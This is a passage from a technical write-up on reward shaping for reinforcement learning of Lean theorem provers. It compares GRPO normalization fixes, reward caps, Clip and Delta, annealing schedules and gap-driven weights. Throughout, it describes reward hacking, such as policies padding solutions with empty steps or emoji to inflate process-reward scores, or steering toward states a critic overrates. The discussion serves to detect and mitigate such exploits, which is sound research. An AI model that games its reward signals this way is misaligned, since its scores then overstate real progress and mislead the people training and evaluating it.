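When one attempt succeeds, a smaller λ gives the three failures nearly equal advantages, as it should. When all four fail, the critic alone determines the update, whatever the weight. Many programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly helps. With a constant of 0.0001, λ would have to fall to about 0.00045 before the advantages halved. Annealing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower them by only about 4%.

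Capping high scores does have some effect, because it changes the spacing between the attempts' scores. With a cap of 0.5, the four scores become 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages become −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. The two highest-scoring failures now get the same advantage, but training still reinforces both.

### Making the weight count

The simplest remedy is to skip every group that contains no verified proof, as Ji and colleagues do when training their Lean prover. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) found a similar filter essential when training a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions by searching documents. Their reward combined answer accuracy with a language model's scores for the reasoning, and they skipped questions for which a group's answers were all correct or all incorrect. With the filter, the model's F1 score, which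 measures overlap with the correct answer, averaged 49.6 on four test sets. Without it, training collapsed and the average was 22.8, below the 44.2 from ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the answers and also had no filter. A plausible reason is that when every answer is wrong, only the reasoning scores determine which attempts the model learns from.

Skipping these groups is safe, but it prevents the critic from helping with the theorems it was meant for. The same is true of giving the bonus only to successful attempts. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), *Posterior-GRPO* does this for programming by making the process reward depend on whether the code runs correctly.

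To keep learning from failed groups, a team can omit the division and use only the difference from the mean. With λ = 0.1, the four failures then have advantages of −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. Kim and Yun do this with their tactic rewards. They divide the proof reward by its standard deviation as usual, but only subtract the group's success rate from each tactic's reward. When all four attempts fail, that rate is zero, so each tactic's advantage is simply the penalty they chose for it. However, common optimizers such as AdamW, which Kim and Yun use, rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients. If nearly every group in training fails, this rescaling will partly cancel the effect of a small λ.

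Another option is to normalize the two rewards separately and apply λ afterwards:

advantage = norm(proof reward) + λ · norm(critic's bonus)

where norm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, or gives 0 if all the values are equal. After normalization, a success and a failure differ by at least 2 in the first term, and any two attempts differ by at most √(2G) in the second. Every success therefore has a higher advantage than every failure if λ is below √(2/G), which is 0.71 for groups of four and 0.29 for groups of 24.

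The next table uses the same four scores with λ = 0.1.

| Method | Best-scoring failure, when all fail | Success, when one of four succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| Skip groups without a proof | 0 | 1.73 |
| Omit the division | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Normalize separately | 0.13 | 1.87 |

Separate normalization still magnifies trivial differences. Four failures scored at 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would get the same advantages as four scored at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Kim and Yun's mixture avoids this because it normalizes only the kernel-verified reward.

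None of these remedies removes the incentive to exploit the critic. If the critic overrates padding on a theorem that the prover never proves, even a small advantage will teach the prover to pad, though more slowly. The delay is useful if the team measures the gap between critic scores and proof outcomes often enough to notice the exploit.

### Putting a ceiling on the score

The clearest comparison of ways to bound a learned reward comes from training on human preferences. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter assistant with PPO, which uses a separate value network to predict future reward. When they lowered the ceiling on the reward, the learned score fell, but a language-model judge preferred the policy's answers more often. They then compared several transformations of the reward. The win rates below are against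 the model before reinforcement learning and are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer's reward | 70.8% |

The clipping probably failed because its ceiling was tied to the running mean, which rose as the policy learned to raise its scores. A cap on a proof-progress critic should therefore be a fixed number.

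The sigmoid is steep near zero, where training starts, and flattens as the reward approaches 1, so the policy gains little by raising an already high score. When Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training, the win rate fell under the rescaled reward but held up under the sigmoid.

They also found that the reward model's predicted preference for an answer tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, and that the relationship weakened above that. A team could look for a similar point in its critic by comparing predicted and actual success in each band of scores. If states scored at 0.9 succeed no more often than states scored at 0.7, the cap belongs at 0.7.

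The benefit was smaller with GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 under the unmodified reward but ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the unmodified reward did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues think that bounded rewards help mainly by stabilizing the value network, which GRPO doesn't have. They did not test mathematics or other reasoning tasks.

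### Clip and Delta

An earlier study bounded step scores in natural-language mathematics. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained small language models with PPO on a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of a process reward model's scores. The policy learned to write many short, empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. A step consisting of the word "nothing" scored only 0.13, but every extra step added to the total, which reached about 146 for one solution.

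They proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes whatever is left above zero:

bonus = min(score − η, 0)

An extra step can then never raise the total. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, and gives the last step no bonus. The scores in between cancel, so the bonus for the whole solution equals the score of its first step. That score is at most 1 and a correct answer earns 5, so an incorrect solution can never receive a higher total reward than a correct one.

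The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. "Greedy" means the model always chose the most probable next word, and "sampled" means it chose each word at random according to the probabilities it assigned.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With unmodified step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
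| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The figures for unmodified step scores come from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell further after that. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but using both improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. The combination also helped larger models on nearly every measure.

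Gao, Xu and colleagues tested for the problem before training, using little compute. They added nonsense steps to correct solutions, or repeated existing steps, and checked whether the total reward rose. It rose with the unmodified scores, and could still rise when they subtracted a fixed penalty for each step or averaged the scores over the length of the solution.

Neither remedy works unchanged with a proof-progress critic. Clip suits a scorer that gives every correct step a score near 1. A critic that estimates the chance of completing a hard proof will score most states low, so Clip would penalize almost every tactic. In the invented example, with η = 0.8 and λ = 1, the successful attempt would earn 1 − 1.55 = −0.55. A prover that stopped at the starting state, scored at 0.30, would earn −0.50, so stopping there would earn more than finishing the proof. The proof reward must exceed the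 largest possible penalty, which requires λ below 0.025 for 50 states and η = 0.8.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, but it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. When the credit for a step includes all later rewards, it equals that step's own score plus any reward for a correct answer. In the invented example, the first tactic of the failed attempt leads to a state scored at 0.45, and the first tactic of the successful attempt leads to one scored at 0.20. Their credits are 0.45 and 1.20, so the successful attempt's tactic correctly ranks higher. If neither attempt had succeeded, the credits would have been 0.45 and 0.20, and training would have favoured the state the critic overrated. Delta stops a prover from collecting bonuses by padding, but the prover can still learn to reach a single overrated state.

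### Lowering the weight on a schedule

The usual argument for annealing is that a prover needs the most guidance early in training, when it proves little by itself. A linear schedule lowers λ by the same amount at every step until it reaches zero.

In the question-answering study by He and colleagues, linear annealing did worst of the schedules they compared. Their own schedule multiplies the extra rewards by

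a(t) = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T)/10))

where t is the current training step and T is the total number. In a run of 1,000 steps, the multiplier stays above 0.99 until about step 850, reaches 0.5 at step 900 and is close to zero by step 950. Linear annealing lowered the rate of exactly correct answers by an average of 2.35 percentage points, which He and colleagues attribute to the extra rewards fading too early. A constant weight was fairly stable but not the best.

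This is weak evidence about schedules. Three of the test sets had 500 questions and the fourth had 125, so the standard error of the average difference would be about two points if the results were independent. The extra rewards were also more trustworthy than the score of a proof-progress critic, which has no finished proof to compare with. The largest contribution came from a language model that had access to the correct answer when it judged whether the search had found enough information.

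A schedule that keeps λ high until late in training is also risky if the prover can exploit the critic. Some policies in the natural-language experiments collapsed within 30 training steps. By step 30 of a 1,000-step run, a linear schedule would have lowered λ by only 3%, and He and colleagues' schedule would have barely lowered it. A final phase with λ = 0 may repair some of the damage, because the prover then learns only from verified proofs. But it can't directly correct bad habits on theorems where every attempt fails, because GRPO then gives no signal.

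### Lowering the weight when the gap widens

Instead of following a calendar, λ can respond to evidence of exploitation. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a rule of this kind to repair assistants that have already learned to exploit a reward model. They first infer what reward would explain the assistant's behaviour and split it into features. Using a small set of known exploits, they identify the features that those exploits inflate. They then retrain the assistant on the remaining features, with a penalty on the exploited ones. After each update, the weight of the penalty changes by

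weight ← max(0, weight + α(H − ε))

where H is the average reward from exploited features, ε is the highest level they tolerate, and α sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty grows while exploitation exceeds the limit and shrinks once it falls below.

For a shaping weight, the sign must be reversed, and the critic–outcome gap can take the place of H:

λ ← min(λ_max, max(0, λ − α(gap − ε)))

Suppose a team checks the gap every ten training steps on 200 states, with λ_max = 0.10 and α = 0.5. The team sets ε to 0.10, about two standard errors above a starting gap of 0.02. The gaps in the table are invented.

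| Training step | Gap | λ, gap-driven | λ, linear over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.097 |
| 40 | 0.21 | 0.020 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.095 |

The gap-driven rule sets λ to zero by step 50 and keeps it there until the gap falls below 0.10, which would most likely happen because the team has retrained the critic. At Reaper-1's search speed, checking the gap 100 times would add about 17% to the compute used for that prover's reinforcement learning.

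The rule will sometimes react to noise. If the measured gap is off by one standard error, about 0.04, λ moves by 0.02, a fifth of its maximum. The gap can also widen because the frozen reference prover has fallen behind the current one. These false alarms do little harm, since the prover goes back to learning from verified proofs. Missing an exploit is more harmful, and an average over all theorems can hide one that occurs only where every attempt fails. A team should therefore measure the gap separately on those theorems. It must also use one of the remedies for GRPO's division, or λ will have no effect on those theorems until it reaches zero.

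In a test in *IR³* that used a second reward model as the true judge, the gap between the learned and true rewards was 1.86 after ordinary PPO, 1.48 with a cap on the reward, and 0.45 with the adaptive penalty. A fixed penalty on the same features did slightly better, at 0.41, and removing the features without any penalty gave 0.62. Most of the improvement therefore came from identifying the exploited features, and the adaptive rule mainly saved Beigi and colleagues from tuning the penalty by hand. They applied it after the original training had finished, and nobody appears to have tested a gap-driven weight while training a Lean prover.

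### Weight zero as the baseline

Even a well-protected critic is worth using only if the prover trained with it beats one trained with λ = 0. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that adding a learned scorer for whole answers to a reward for correct answers did not improve greedy accuracy, which was 30.6% with or without the scorer.

Kim and Yun provide the closest comparison in Lean, although their step rewards came from Lean's error messages and they did not test a learned critic. They trained two provers and gave each 64 attempts per theorem on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

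| Training reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Verified proofs only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

For STP-Lean on MiniF2F, the combined reward improved on supervised training by 2.5 percentage points, but rewarding verified proofs alone accounts for 1.2 of those. The remaining 1.3 points amount to about three of the 244 theorems, and STP-Lean did not improve on ProofNet. Error messages show which tactics Lean rejects but not which valid tactics make progress, so an accurate critic could in principle add more. It would also bring back the risk of exploitation, which Kim and Yun's rewards largely avoid.

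Ji and colleagues settled on an even simpler reward for Leanabell-Prover-V2. The result of Lean's check counts for about 1.0 and correct formatting for about 0.2, so the formatting bonus stays well below the reward for a proof. They also tried rewards built from Lean's detailed feedback, without favourable results. They dealt with sparse rewards partly by keeping only theorems that the starting prover solved in one to four of eight attempts. A prover with a one-in-eight chance of success will fail all 24 attempts in a training group only about 4% of the time, so nearly every group contains a verified proof to learn from.

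More recent provers have also kept learned scores out of the reward. NanoProof and Reaper-1, both from 2026, have critics but train their provers only on verified proofs. Neither project reports trying a critic's score in the reward, so their results don't show whether it would have made the provers worse.

A fair test would give both runs the same starting prover, the same theorems and the same total compute, including the searches that check and retrain the critic. The run with λ = 0 would have no risk of exploiting the critic, and it could use the compute for those searches to sample larger groups, which would more often contain a verified proof.

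The test also needs more theorems than MiniF2F contains. With a success rate near 60%, the difference between two independent runs on 244 theorems has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,800 theorems, or fewer if both provers attempt the same theorems and tend to prove the same ones. The team should also repeat each run with different random seeds and report separately on theorems the λ = 0 run never proved, because those are the ones the critic is supposed to help prove.
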